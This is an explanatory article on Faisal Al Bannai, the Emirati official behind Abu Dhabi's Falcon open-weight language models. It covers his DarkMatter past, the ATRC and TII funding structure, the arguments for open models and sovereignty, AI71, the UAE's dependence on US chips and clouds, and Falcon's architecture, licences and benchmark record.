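# Faisal Al Bannai and the UAE's open-model strategy through Falcon

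## Al Bannai's career and the state bodies behind Falcon

Faisal Al Bannai is an Emirati businessman and official. As secretary-general, he runs the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), an Abu Dhabi government body, and oversees the emirate's state artificial intelligence laboratory. He also chairs EDGE, a state-owned defence group, and advises the president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, on technology. The president appointed him adviser, with the rank of minister, in April 2024, according to The National's *UAE President issues federal decree to appoint advanced technology adviser* (2024). He still held all three posts in June 2026, according to Business Today Middle East's *H.E. Faisal Al Bannai* (2026).

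Falcon is a family of AI models that the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), ATRC's applied research arm, first announced in March 2023. TII lets anyone download most of them for free. Unlike most advocates of publishing AI models, Al Bannai drafts a government research budget and advises a head of state, so his opinions on the subject are a fair guide to what Abu Dhabi may do.

### What an open model is

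A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next likely fragment. Developers train it by running it over a large amount of text and gradually adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions, rather than writing the rules by hand. The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size. Falcon 40B has 40 billion, and TII trained it on one trillion text fragments, according to *Man on a Mission*, Thomas's profile of Al Bannai for the magazine Inc. Arabia. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the model takes up about 80 gigabytes, which is too much for most laptops but easy for a data centre to handle.

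The valuable part of a trained model is its parameters, also called weights. Many companies keep theirs on their own servers and sell access, so they can change the terms or cut a customer off. A developer that releases open weights gives up that control. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without any connection to its maker, or train it further on private data, and the maker cannot recall the copies.

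Open source is a stricter standard than open weights and comes from ordinary software. The licence must not restrict how the model is used, and the developer must also publish what is needed to rebuild it. Many people use the two terms interchangeably. Thomas calls Falcon open source, and so does TIME, which put Al Bannai on its 2024 list of the 100 most influential people in AI.

### Axiom and DarkMatter

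Al Bannai worked in trade before he moved into AI. His official biography, EDGE Group's *His Excellency Faisal Al Bannai* (2025), lists a degree in finance from Boston University and a master's in shipping trade and finance from City University in Britain. In 1997 he founded Axiom Telecom, a mobile phone distributor whose annual turnover grew to $2.5 billion. His second company was the cybersecurity firm DarkMatter, whose founding Thomas dates to 2014 and others to 2015.

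DarkMatter is the most disputed part of Al Bannai's record, and EDGE Group left it out of the biography. He was chief executive of the firm, which had about 650 employees, when foreign journalists visited its headquarters in early 2018. He told them that government agencies made up 80 per cent of its customers, but that the firm was entirely private and its dealings with the state were "a pure commercial transaction". The Associated Press published his answers on February 1 of that year in *UAE cyber firm DarkMatter slowly steps out of the shadows*.

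Al Bannai denied that DarkMatter took part in offensive hacking or kept a store of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the maker that an attacker can use to break in. He pointed to Katim, a secure mobile phone, as a sign of the firm's defensive purpose. He readily admitted hiring former analysts of the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts communications, and said he wanted their experience. He was fairly candid about surveillance. A subsidiary had a data contract with the Dubai police, and he suggested that officers could pool hours of video to track anyone in the emirate. He left the ethical decisions about such uses to the government customers.

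Al Bannai denied a 2016 account by Simone Margaritelli, an Italian hacker, of a job interview in which a company representative described a plan to place electronic probes all over the UAE's major cities. The Intercept (2016) reported that the probes would let DarkMatter and the government infect and trace every device in, say, a shopping mall. The account rests on Margaritelli's recollection of one meeting.

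A year after the interview, Reuters' *Inside the UAE's secret hacking team of American mercenaries* (2019) provided much stronger evidence from nine former operatives and thousands of pages of internal documents. They described Project Raven, a hacking unit that worked for the UAE's signals intelligence agency out of a converted mansion in Abu Dhabi. American contractors from CyberPoint, a Maryland company, built it up from 2009. Managers told new recruits in one briefing that the job was purely defensive, then explained in a second briefing immediately afterwards that this was a cover story. The Americans found the weak points and prepared the intrusions, and an Emirati usually launched the attack.

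The unit targeted militants, foreign governments, journalists and human rights activists. Former operatives credited it with helping to break up an Islamic State network in the country. In late 2015 Emirati officials, uneasy that foreigners controlled a core security programme, decided to move it to DarkMatter. The Americans could join the firm or go home. In 2016 and 2017 the unit used Karma, a tool that could break into an iPhone without any action by its owner, against hundreds of targets.

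Reuters named Al Bannai as DarkMatter's founder but did not accuse him of directing any of this. Former operatives said most of the firm's executives did not know Raven's true purpose. Neither Al Bannai nor Karim Sabbagh, who had by then succeeded him as chief executive, responded to interview requests. Jonathan Cole, who had worked on targeting for Raven, later told The Intercept (2019) that the unit searched the internet for mentions of DarkMatter to make sure nobody connected the company's name to the hacking.

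The firm soon lost business because of the reporting. DarkMatter also ran a certificate authority, a service that verifies the identity of websites so that browsers can make encrypted connections to them. Browser makers choose which authorities to trust, and a dishonest authority could help an eavesdropper read traffic that users believe is private. DarkMatter already held six certificates that browsers accepted because QuoVadis, an established authority, backed them. It now wanted Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, to trust it directly.

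On July 9, 2019, after more than four months of public discussion, Wayne Thayer, who ran Mozilla's certificate policy, recommended refusing the request and also withdrawing trust from the six existing certificates. He thought four independent, well-sourced articles made the spying allegations credible, though he did not claim to have proof, and he considered Mozilla's first duty to be to its users. He also took Al Bannai's ownership into account. DarkMatter had argued that its certificate business was separate from its security business, but by the firm's own statement Al Bannai was the "sole beneficial shareholder" of the group, and he also controlled DigitalTrust, the company taking over the certificate business.

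DigitalTrust protested the next day. It called the decision an example of anti-UAE bias, said it had met Mozilla's technical requirements for three years running, and accused Mozilla of letting a single media allegation outweigh hundreds of audit controls. Kathleen Wilson, Thayer's colleague, nevertheless adopted his recommendation. The firm could still issue certificates, but only under an established authority that kept the keys. Mozilla acted on its judgment of the risk, without establishing that DarkMatter had hacked anyone.

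The allegations are now before a US court. Loujain al-Hathloul, a Saudi activist who campaigned for women's right to drive, sued DarkMatter and three of its former managers, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, in December 2021. She alleges that they used Karma to take data from her iPhone, including during a visit to the United States in late 2017. She also alleges that the hack contributed to her arrest in the UAE in March 2018, her transfer to Saudi Arabia and her torture there. Judge Karin Immergut of the federal court in Oregon initially dismissed the suit for lack of jurisdiction, Courthouse News reported. Al-Hathloul then filed an amended complaint with more detail on the events' connections to the United States.

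This time the suit survived in part. In August 2025, *Opinion and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Immergut, 2025) allowed the claims under the main US anti-hacking law to proceed against the firm and the three men, but dismissed a separate claim, against the men alone, that their conduct amounted to a crime against humanity. A judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling means only that the case can go on. In its answer, filed on October 1, 2025, DarkMatter Group (2025) denied the hacking and denied that Project Raven had passed to it, but admitted that it had employed the three managers. As of that filing, no court had decided what happened.

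The best evidence against the firm comes from the deferred prosecution agreement that the managers signed with the US Justice Department in 2021, under which prosecutors drop charges if the defendants keep to certain terms. According to Immergut's summary, the managers agreed that they had knowingly conspired to break the anti-hacking law and other laws while at CyberPoint and DarkMatter. Zero Day's *Former NSA Hacker Describes Being Recruited for UAE Spy Program* reported that the charges included helping the UAE to obtain zero-day exploits. This is hard to reconcile with what Al Bannai told journalists about the company in 2018. However, the three were seconded to a government cyber unit while they kept DarkMatter email addresses and benefits, so it is arguable whether the work was the firm's or the state's.

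This does not mean that Al Bannai lied. He is not a defendant, and Immergut's summary of the allegations does not name him. He may have been among the executives who did not know. But he still held the title of chief executive on February 20, 2018, and he still owned the group in mid-2019. The 2018 date is that of his interview for MEED's *Cybersecurity can no longer be treated in isolation* (2018), less than three months after the alleged intrusion into al-Hathloul's phone. His responsibility for the company in those years is clear enough, but nobody has publicly established what he knew of Raven.

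### EDGE

In 2019 the UAE merged more than 25 entities into EDGE, a state-owned group, and chose Al Bannai as its first chief executive and managing director. EDGE makes weapon systems and equipment for electronic warfare and cyber protection. He became executive chairman in January 2022, according to Gulf Business' *Faisal Al Bannai* (2022), and is now chairman of the board. The group had $12.8 billion of orders on its books in December 2024.

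Al Bannai's defence and research jobs have overlapped from the beginning. He was still running EDGE day to day when Abu Dhabi appointed him to ATRC in May 2020, as EDGE Group announced in *His Excellency Faisal Al Bannai Appointed as Secretary General* (2020). He also sits on the emirate's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council and on the governing bodies of two universities.

### How ATRC works and who pays

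ATRC belongs to Abu Dhabi, one of the seven emirates that make up the UAE. The emirate's ruler created ATRC by a law of May 20, 2020, published in the Government of Abu Dhabi's *The Official Gazette* (2020). ATRC proposes research policy to the Executive Council, the emirate's cabinet, and sets priorities for advanced technology. It can also run research programmes, award grants and found companies.

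This law gives Al Bannai wide powers, but mostly to propose. As secretary-general, he manages ATRC's daily work and drafts its strategy, budget and organisational structure, which the board must approve before they go to the Executive Council for final approval. The board's first chairman was Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, a son of the current UAE president and now crown prince of Abu Dhabi. Al Bannai has a seat on the board because of his office. ATRC must also report to the Executive Council every three months on its work and finances. Al Bannai therefore sets out AI policy as a senior official who has to persuade his superiors, with the ruling family close above him in the hierarchy.

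Three organisations do the work under ATRC. According to ATRC's own timeline, TII and ASPIRE started in 2020 and VentureOne in 2022. Thomas describes how a project is meant to pass between them:

1. ASPIRE, the programme manager, asks companies and public bodies what problems they have in six priority fields, among them healthcare, transport and security, and writes up each problem as a research task.
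2. TII, which had some 1,200 researchers in ten centres in 2024, proposes a solution with a timetable and a budget, and the client approves it.
3. ASPIRE funds the research and checks its progress on the client's behalf. It also runs open competitions, which it calls grand challenges.
4. VentureOne turns a successful result into a product, either by licensing it to an existing company or by founding a new one. AI71, which sells products built on Falcon, began this way.

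Falcon fits this scheme only loosely, because a general-purpose model that anyone can download has no single client to define the problem or buy the result.

The Abu Dhabi government appears to provide most of ATRC's funding. The law lists annual government appropriations first among ATRC's resources, though it gives no amounts. ATRC may also keep the returns on its investments, accept donations with the Executive Council's approval, and take outside money for specific research. TIME reports that the Falcon models ATRC built in 2023 cost "millions of dollars" and credits Al Bannai with the decision to release them for free. A private laboratory would normally have to earn that money back from its users, but because the emirate covered the cost, Al Bannai could seek something other than revenue from them.

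## Al Bannai's case for open models and national control of AI

### Reputation and talent

Al Bannai's first aim for Falcon was recognition. Before its release "we were not on the map", he told Perrigo, who reported on the country's AI plans for TIME in March 2024. A team of 25 computer scientists used 4,000 chips to train the model that brought the UAE this recognition. Al Bannai reasoned that if the model was as good as the team believed, the gain in reputation would repay the whole investment. He also expected a good free model to attract talent, TIME reported later that year.

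The plan depended on publication because outsiders can test a downloaded model themselves instead of relying on its maker's claims. It seems to have helped the UAE's reputation. Philipp Schmid, a researcher at Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, told Perrigo that people in his field learned almost overnight that the UAE could train models and would publish them. Schmid's employer depends on open models, so he is likely to favor them, but he is also in a good position to know how the field reacted.

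There is less evidence on talent. TIME judged that the plan had worked but gave no recruitment figures. In May 2024 the UAE and Saudi Arabia were still importing much of their engineering expertise, according to OODA Loop's *UAE Releases New Falcon AI Model to Challenge Meta, OpenAI*. That explains why Abu Dhabi would want to attract foreign researchers, but it isn't evidence that Falcon attracted any.

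This kind of reputation also has to be renewed with new models. When TII released Falcon 2 that month, Al Bannai said that the UAE could "still punch way above our weight", as quoted in The Express Tribune's *UAE releases new AI model to compete with big tech* (2024). He told another interviewer that TII had beaten larger developers with "a fraction of their compute". TII said the first Falcon had been downloaded more than 43 million times, while Meta claimed 170 million downloads for its latest Llama model. One developer can download a model many times, so neither figure is a count of users. Still, Falcon already had a much larger rival among free models, and each new release from Meta made the most recent Falcon less remarkable.

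### An alternative to the large companies

Al Bannai's second argument, which he made to TIME, is that other countries need a good open alternative to "proprietary AI from the large players". A hospital or ministry normally has to send its data to the supplier's servers to use a closed model, but not to use an open model it has downloaded.

Al Bannai has usually argued that open models give people more choice. "The global community requires diverse options", he said in November 2023, according to AGBI's *Abu Dhabi sets up business to leverage AI expertise* (2023), and he wanted people to have those options whether or not they preferred a proprietary model. Hakim Hacid, chief researcher at his institute, TII, went further in an interview for Rest of World's *The UAE is giving away its advanced AI*, saying that access to AI "must be a right for everyone". Hacid also described open release as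 a way for Falcon to stand out from its competitors, which is closer to Al Bannai's own reasoning.

The third argument is about the UAE itself. On October 7, 2026, TII announced Falcon-Emirati, a model for the Emirati dialect. Al Bannai said in Arabic that having such capabilities in the country gives it "real freedom" to keep developing them and to set its own priorities (Al Bayan, *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية*, 2026). Najwa Aaraj, TII's chief executive, said that sovereign AI (AI that a state can run, change and control without a foreign supplier's consent) requires models that understand language as people use it every day.

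This third argument supports owning a model but does not require publishing it, since the UAE would control Falcon just as fully if TII kept the weights secret. A state could also control a model without building one, by downloading Llama and running it domestically. The best reason for Abu Dhabi to train its own is that a foreign developer has little incentive to work on the Emirati dialect, and may stop publishing or tighten its licence with the next version. But a country that adopts Falcon is in the same position towards Abu Dhabi, because it can keep its current copy but cannot make TII publish another.

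### The United States, China and DeepSeek

Al Bannai has said little in public about the rivalry between the United States and China. His best-known remark on the subject is about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In early 2025 DeepSeek released a strong and apparently cheap model, and American technology shares fell sharply. At the World Governments Summit in Dubai that February, Al Bannai called this "fantastic news" because it proved that "this game is at its beginning". *UAE to launch DeepSeek-inspired AI models* (Harris, 2025) reported that the UAE was planning similar models.

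He had reason to be pleased. A country of ten million people will probably lose if the best models always go to whoever spends the most, but it has a chance if clever engineering can make up for a smaller budget. He returned to the idea in May 2025, saying that AI leadership was "not about scale for the sake of scale", according to Cyprus Mail's *UAE launches Arabic language AI model as Gulf race gathers pace* (2025). However, DeepSeek was also a competitor. It had published its weights too, so a government looking for a free alternative to the American companies no longer had to consider Falcon.

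Al Bannai takes no position on China in any of this. He spoke about transparency and access to AI at the 2024 summit, but he seems to have made no comparable remark at the 2026 summit.

Other Emirati officials have been much more direct, and they have sided with Washington. Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, said in June 2024 that he expected "complete alignment between the UAE and the U.S." on AI. A government strategist told visiting American scholars, "We put all our eggs in one basket working with the U.S." Both remarks appear in *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a January 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

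This alignment came under pressure from American officials, who told the UAE in 2023 to choose between American and Chinese technology. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, then removed its Chinese hardware and gave up its stakes in Chinese companies. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. CSIS questioned how complete the break with China was. G42's Chinese stakes had reportedly gone to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm overseen by the same adviser, and the state telecoms company e& was still working with Huawei.

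Rest of World nevertheless described the UAE as a neutral power between the two countries. That description is hard to defend now. In November 2026 the UAE was one of three countries deepening their cooperation with Washington as the Trump administration tried to reduce China's advantage in technology, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026).

### AI71 and the private data

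ATRC wants revenue as well as reputation, and plans to earn it through AI71, a company it launched in November 2023. The base model stays free, and customers pay AI71 to adapt it to their work or install it privately on their own machines. The first products were LAW71 for lawyers, RAZI71 for medicine and ASK71 for education, according to Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi launches new global AI company*. AI71 also hoped to sell to foreign governments that wanted to keep their data private.

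At the launch, Al Bannai promised "a firm commitment to perpetually open sourcing our Falcon AI models". He also promised to "bring back control to the owner of the data" in an interview with Cabral (2023) for *Abu Dhabi launches new AI company*, where he called the data held by the country and its large organisations "the fuel in the AI era".

The next year, he told TIME that anyone can collect text from public sources, but "the real jewel is in the private data", such as the records of hospitals and state-backed industries. The UAE was willing to use those records to train proprietary models for government and business clients. This is consistent with the 2023 promise, which covered only the Falcon models, but it means Abu Dhabi would give away its general-purpose models and keep the more valuable specialised ones.

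AI71's known business is modest. TAMM, Abu Dhabi's platform for government services, agreed to pilot the Falcon models, according to the emirate's Department of Government Enablement. By September 2024 a version of Falcon was also going into the UAE's healthcare system. In May 2025 AI71's products were on sale in the online marketplace of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm (Amazon, 2025). Chiara Marcati, AI71's chief AI advisory and business officer, said the partnership would help the company expand abroad. Neither a pilot nor a marketplace listing amounts to a large contract, and AI71 does not seem to have made its revenue public, so it is impossible to say whether the free model is paying for itself.

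The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang has made the most serious objection to the private-data plan. Writing for Project Syndicate in 2024, she argued that authoritarian government is one of the UAE's advantages in AI. Developers in Europe and the United States face strict privacy rules and copyright lawsuits when they collect data. The UAE has let its companies train models on anonymised hospital records and on data from state-backed industries. Zhang accepted that authoritarian countries have privacy laws, but thought they enforce them loosely when AI development is a national goal. She concluded that a democracy could not copy the UAE's approach.

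Most of Zhang's evidence comes from China. She relied on research by David Yang and co-authors, who found that Chinese AI firms with government contracts tend to be more innovative because the contracts give them access to data. She extended this finding to the UAE largely by analogy, but Al Bannai has made the analogy more convincing by naming the same hospital and industrial records as his country's advantage.

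In Al Bannai's defence, the hospital records are anonymised, by Zhang's own account, and AI71 promises that each client will control its data. That promise is weaker than it sounds, because the "owner of the data" Al Bannai refers to is a hospital or a ministry. The arrangement gives patients no say over the records that organisation holds about them.

Zhang's objection applies mainly to the products that AI71 sells. A foreign ministry that downloads Falcon and runs it on its own computers sends nothing to Abu Dhabi, which is an advantage given Al Bannai's history at DarkMatter. But the more Abu Dhabi relies on its "jewel" of private data, the less it will be able to release openly. Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text, so TII could not safely publish one trained on medical files.

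### The Falcon Foundation and the foreign deals

Companies and governments hesitate to build on free software if its only sponsor may lose interest. ATRC intended the Falcon Foundation to address this problem. Al Bannai announced it at the World Governments Summit in February 2024 as a non-profit to which TII pledged $300 million. It would pay for open-source projects, provide computing resources for research on Falcon and help adapt the models to particular industries, according to CXO Insight Middle East's *UAE’s Technology Innovation Institute Launches ‘Falcon Foundation’* (2024).

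The obvious model was the Linux Foundation, which supports the free Linux operating system. Middle East AI News' *Could Falcon become the Linux of AI?* drew the comparison that week. It argued that Abu Dhabi's money and contacts with other governments gave Falcon an advantage over its rivals, but that Falcon's foundation would still have to win over software companies and large buyers.

TII promised "transparent governance models" and cooperative decisions among contributors, with professors from universities around the world as ambassadors. It named no board, voting rules or timetable for the money. These details matter because a foundation with a single large donor depends on that donor, however open it claims to be. The $300 million pledge was also dozens of times what ATRC had spent on training its 2023 Falcon model. Nearly three years later, no accounts or list of grants seem to be public,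 and there is no good evidence that TII has spent the money.

Serbia and the Brazilian state of São Paulo signed memoranda of understanding on Falcon at the 2024 summit. That September, TIME also named Uzbekistan and wrote that all three had "bought into Al Bannai's open source vision". Such memoranda usually don't commit anyone to install or buy anything. There is no sign so far of a working public service built on Falcon in any of the three places, although a government can use a downloaded model without telling anyone. Hacid has said that schools and governments in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America have shown strong interest, but he did not name a customer.

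São Paulo would have been the best test of whether governments value control over their models, because it produces about 30 per cent of Brazil's economic output and could afford a commercial service. If it had chosen Falcon, that would have been good evidence that they do, but the memorandum alone is weak evidence.

### American clouds, chips and models

The strongest argument against Al Bannai's claim of independence is that Falcon relies on American suppliers at almost every stage, including Amazon, one of the large technology companies to which it is meant to be an alternative. Amazon says TII trained the Falcon models on AWS infrastructure. AWS also agreed to supply AI71 with computing capacity when the company started in 2023.

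The reply is that this dependence ends when training does, because Amazon cannot switch off the finished weights. That is useful in a region where cloud services have proved vulnerable. Iran struck American-operated data centres in the Gulf in retaliation during the 2026 war, according to the Baker Institute (2026). A disruption of Amazon's cloud in the Gulf also forced the news site that published TRENDS MENA's *TAMM partners with AI71 to use UAE’s Falcon series LLMs* to move to a temporary backup. Copies of an open model survive such disruptions if somebody has stored them elsewhere, but customers who reach Falcon through Amazon do not have that protection.

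Chips are a more lasting problem, because TII needs them for every new model and the US government decides who may buy the best ones. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* describes how Gulf countries planned their AI projects expecting Washington to approve the sales, and how the delays held them back. The United States lifted its restrictions on the UAE in July 2026, according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). Chris McGuire, who led White House policy on chip exports under President Biden, warned that the UAE would become "a back door for China". A later president who agreed with him could restore the restrictions.

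The UAE also depends heavily on one manufacturer, Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 during an espionage scandal, and Al-Monitor's *What does Nvidia CEO’s resignation mean for the Middle East’s AI buildout?* (2026) warned that this could affect the region's technology sector.

Emirati officials do not deny any of this, but they say the dependence is mutual. In a statement published by the UAE Embassy, Yousef Al Otaiba, the ambassador in Washington, welcomed an earlier export authorisation as a gain for both countries. American companies do want the UAE's cheap energy and fast construction, and G42, OpenAI, Nvidia and others are building a large computing cluster called Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi. But the UAE is more exposed. American companies could build elsewhere at greater cost, whereas China, CSIS judged in early 2025, could not yet match the American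 package of chips, models and cloud services at scale.

The most recent challenge came from Abu Dhabi's own government. On November 2, 2026, less than four weeks after Al Bannai's statement on Falcon-Emirati, organisations in the emirate signed four agreements with OpenAI. ADNOC, the state oil company, will use OpenAI's models across its operations, and the state investor Mubadala will use them to analyse investments. Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, will spend five years helping OpenAI bring its models to the UAE's government, businesses and schools. The fourth agreement covers a system that helps officials check applications for permits and certificates against the rules. Its first pilot, on food imports, is running, according to Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026).

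The choice of partners makes this especially uncomfortable for ATRC. The Department of Government Enablement, which leads the permit project, signed a memorandum with AI71 in 2023. Crown Prince Sheikh Khaled, who launched AI71 and was the first chairman of ATRC's board, watched the signing with OpenAI. If the emirate that owns Falcon prefers an American model for its own offices, Serbia may reasonably ask why it should choose differently. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that regional funds are also discussing a share in OpenAI's next financing round, of $20 billion to $30 billion.

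A defender can answer that Al Bannai argued for choice in 2023 and never asked governments to avoid proprietary models. The permit system also has safeguards. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials make the final decisions and that the computing takes place in data centres inside the UAE. Local computing makes it easier to keep government data in the country, but it does not give Abu Dhabi control of the model, which OpenAI can still change or withdraw.

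The UAE's independence is therefore fairly narrow. It can run and modify the Falcon models it already has without anyone's permission, if it has the machines. It also has a team that knows how to train new models, though researchers recruited abroad can leave. It would need more chips to train a much larger successor, and Washington's permission to get them. Its use of OpenAI's models depends on an American company subject to American law.

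I see Falcon as insurance against losing access to better models. It can be worth having even if Abu Dhabi never has to rely on it, and it may help Abu Dhabi bargain with its suppliers. Its value depends on how well it could replace their models if they withdrew.

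## How open and how capable the Falcon models are

Falcon began with large general-purpose models, but since 2024 TII has mostly built small or specialised ones. The table lists the main releases, with sizes in billions of parameters. "Falcon licence" means one of TII's own licences, which allow free use except for a list of forbidden purposes.

| Model | Date | Size | Licence | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
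| Falcon 40B | May 2023 | 40B | Apache 2.0, after a brief licence with a fee | First place on a public leaderboard |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180B | Responsible-use licence | TII's largest published model |
| Falcon 2 | May 2024 | 11B | Falcon licence | A version that reads images |
| Falcon Mamba | August 2024 | 7B | Falcon licence | Mamba layers instead of attention |
| Falcon 3 | December 2024 | 1B to 10B | Falcon licence | A family of small models |
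| Falcon-H1 | May 2025 | 0.5B to 34B | Falcon licence | Attention and Mamba side by side |
| Falcon-H1R | January 2026 | 7B | Falcon licence | Long step-by-step reasoning |
| Falcon Perception | March 2026 | – | – | Outlines objects in a picture from a description |
| Falcon-Emirati | October 2026 | 7B | Announced for TII's chat service | Emirati dialect |

### How TII built them

TII relied on ordinary web pages to train Falcon, although many developers in 2023 believed that a strong model needed carefully chosen sources, such as books and scientific papers. Its researchers filtered the pages and removed duplicates, which left about five trillion tokens, the text fragments that a model reads. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in tests on small models, web text alone could do better than curated collections. TII trained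 Falcon 180B on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips, compared with 384 for Falcon 40B, and used more than 15 times as much computation.

These early models were transformers, like nearly all language models of the time. A transformer relies on attention, which compares each token with every earlier one and draws on the most relevant. This lets the model find an exact name or number from many pages back, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, from about half a million for 1,000 tokens to about two million for 2,000.

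A Mamba layer reads the text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size. At each token it updates the summary h and produces an output y:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ  and  yₜ = Cₜhₜ

Here x is the new token, A sets how much of the old summary to keep, B sets how much of the new token to add, and C selects what the layer passes on. These settings depend on the token, so the model can learn to keep a name and drop a filler word. Doubling the length of the text only doubles the computation, and the summary takes up the same amount of memory however long the text is. But a fixed-size summary cannot hold every detail of a long document.

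TII first tried Mamba on its own. Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues (2024), in *Falcon Mamba*, trained a 7B model without any attention on 5.8 trillion tokens. They reported that it beat Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon 2, and argued that a pure Mamba model could match one that combined Mamba with attention. Within a year TII had adopted the combination anyway. In *Falcon-H1* (2025), each layer runs attention and Mamba side by side on the same input, then joins their results. The team divided the capacity of a test model into eight parts and tried all 21 permitted ways of sharing them between attention, Mamba and the model's ordinary processing units. The best arrangement gave attention only one part, because a little attention is enough for precise look-ups and Mamba handles most of the rest with little compute.

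The Technology Innovation Institute compared the speed of Falcon-H1 with that of Qwen2.5-32B, a transformer from the Chinese company Alibaba. On long texts, Falcon-H1 processed input up to four times as fast and generated output up to eight times as fast, but the transformer was slightly faster on short ones. Falcon-H1's design therefore suits a court or hospital with long files better than a service that answers brief questions.

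### The licences

At first, TII required users whose commercial applications of Falcon 40B earned more than $1 million to pay a 10 per cent "authorization fee", according to *Falcon Ascends*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A company that earned $3 million from a product built on the model would have owed $300,000 if the fee applied to all of that revenue, or $200,000 if it applied only to revenue above the threshold. Either sum could exceed the profit on a product with thin margins. TII soon switched to Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model without paying.

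TII tightened the terms again for Falcon 180B. Almazrouei and colleagues call all their models' licences permissive, but they list Apache 2.0 for the two smaller models and a "Responsible use license" for Falcon 180B. Users had to follow an acceptable-use policy, and companies needed separate permission from TII to offer the model to others as a hosted service.

The hosting rule mattered because very few people could run Falcon 180B themselves. Almazrouei and colleagues suggest using eight data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes in total. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) gives a lower minimum of 320 gigabytes, but says that needing even this much memory contradicts one of the main advantages of open models. A hospital without such machines would normally rent access from a cloud company, a service TII had restricted.

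The later licences are simpler. Malartic, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Falcon2-11B Technical Report*, released Falcon 2 under terms based on Apache 2.0 with an added acceptable-use policy, and TII has used roughly the same terms for its main language models since. In its launch post for Falcon-H1, TII calls the models both "open-source" and "open-weight", but only "open-weight" is accurate because TII forbids some uses. The difference is small for most businesses, which can still sell products built on the model without paying TII.

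The Arabic models depart further from Al Bannai's 2023 promise of "perpetually open sourcing" Falcon. TII launched Falcon Arabic in May 2025 without making it available to download, though Middle East AI News' *Falcon 3 LLM series gets first Arabic model* reported that it might later be released under a special licence. Falcon-H1, announced at the same time, could be downloaded immediately.

TII seems to have handled Falcon-Emirati similarly. Al Bayan reported that users would reach it through Falcon Chat, TII's online service, and mentioned no downloadable weights. TII may intend wider access, since Alsuwaidi (2026), in *Falcon-Emirati*, presented the model on Hugging Face, where TII normally publishes its weights, and Hacid said that developers could build applications on the new capabilities. But if Falcon Chat remains the only way to use the model, an Emirati bank will have to send its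 customers' words to TII's servers, the kind of dependence Al Bannai warns about when the supplier is a large foreign company.

### What TII publishes besides the weights

A licence says what people may do with a model, but not whether they could rebuild it. The most detailed outside check on this is OSAI Index's *Falcon*, an entry in the European Open Source AI Index, which the Dutch Research Council supports. In September 2025 it assessed Falcon-H1-34B on 14 points:

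| Item | Finding |
|---|---|
| Training data of the base model | Only a small sample available |
| Data for training it to follow instructions | Described in the technical report |
| Weights of the base model | Published |
| Weights of the instruction-trained model | Published |
| Training code | None found |
| Documentation of the code | None found |
| Hardware used | Described in the technical report |
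| Technical report | Published |
| Peer-reviewed paper | None found |
| Model card (a standard summary of the model) | Comprehensive |
| Datasheet (a standard description of the data) | None found |
| Software package | Available for an earlier Falcon model |
| Interface for other programs | None found |
| Licence | Not an open licence |

Data and code are the serious gaps, because nobody can reproduce a model without them. TII was fairly generous with data in 2023, when it released 600 billion tokens of its web collection, about 12 per cent of the total. The index still relies on that sample for Falcon-H1, but TII trained the 34B model on about 18 trillion tokens, more than three times the whole 2023 collection, so the sample reveals much less about Falcon-H1 than about Falcon 40B. TII had already used what Malartic and colleagues call a "proprietary mixture" of high-quality text in the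 final stage of Falcon 2's training.

Published weights are still valuable to researchers because they let outsiders disable parts of a model, which is impossible when its owner keeps it on a private server. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) used the smallest Falcon-H1 to study how hybrid models work, disabling the attention and Mamba parts separately in each of its 36 layers. The experiments required only one graphics chip.

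### The 2023 leaderboard

Much of Falcon's reputation comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of downloadable models that Hugging Face ran. In 2023 Falcon 40B narrowly passed Meta's LLaMA to rank first by average score on four tests. The Department of Government Enablement later said that Falcon 180B had also ranked first.

Researchers soon questioned the comparison with LLaMA, because the leaderboard gave LLaMA a much lower score than Meta had reported on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Hugging Face found that the gap came from the scoring method. The original test checks which answer letter the model gives the highest probability, whereas the leaderboard's software compared the full text of the answers. Under the original method, the largest LLaMA beat Falcon 40B on MMLU. TII was not responsible for the discrepancy, and Falcon's result was still respectable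 for the smaller of the two models. But its lead was not secure, since it depended on how one of the leaderboard's four tests was scored.

TII made a bolder claim for Falcon 180B, which Almazrouei and colleagues called, to their knowledge, "one of the three best language models in the world", alongside OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 Large. Their evidence for the comparison with Google's model was reasonable, but they could compare Falcon with GPT-4 on only a limited set of tasks. They also acknowledged that fair comparisons are difficult because developers choose and run tests in such different ways. Falcon 180B was probably the best open model at the time, but its place among the top three models overall is much less certain.

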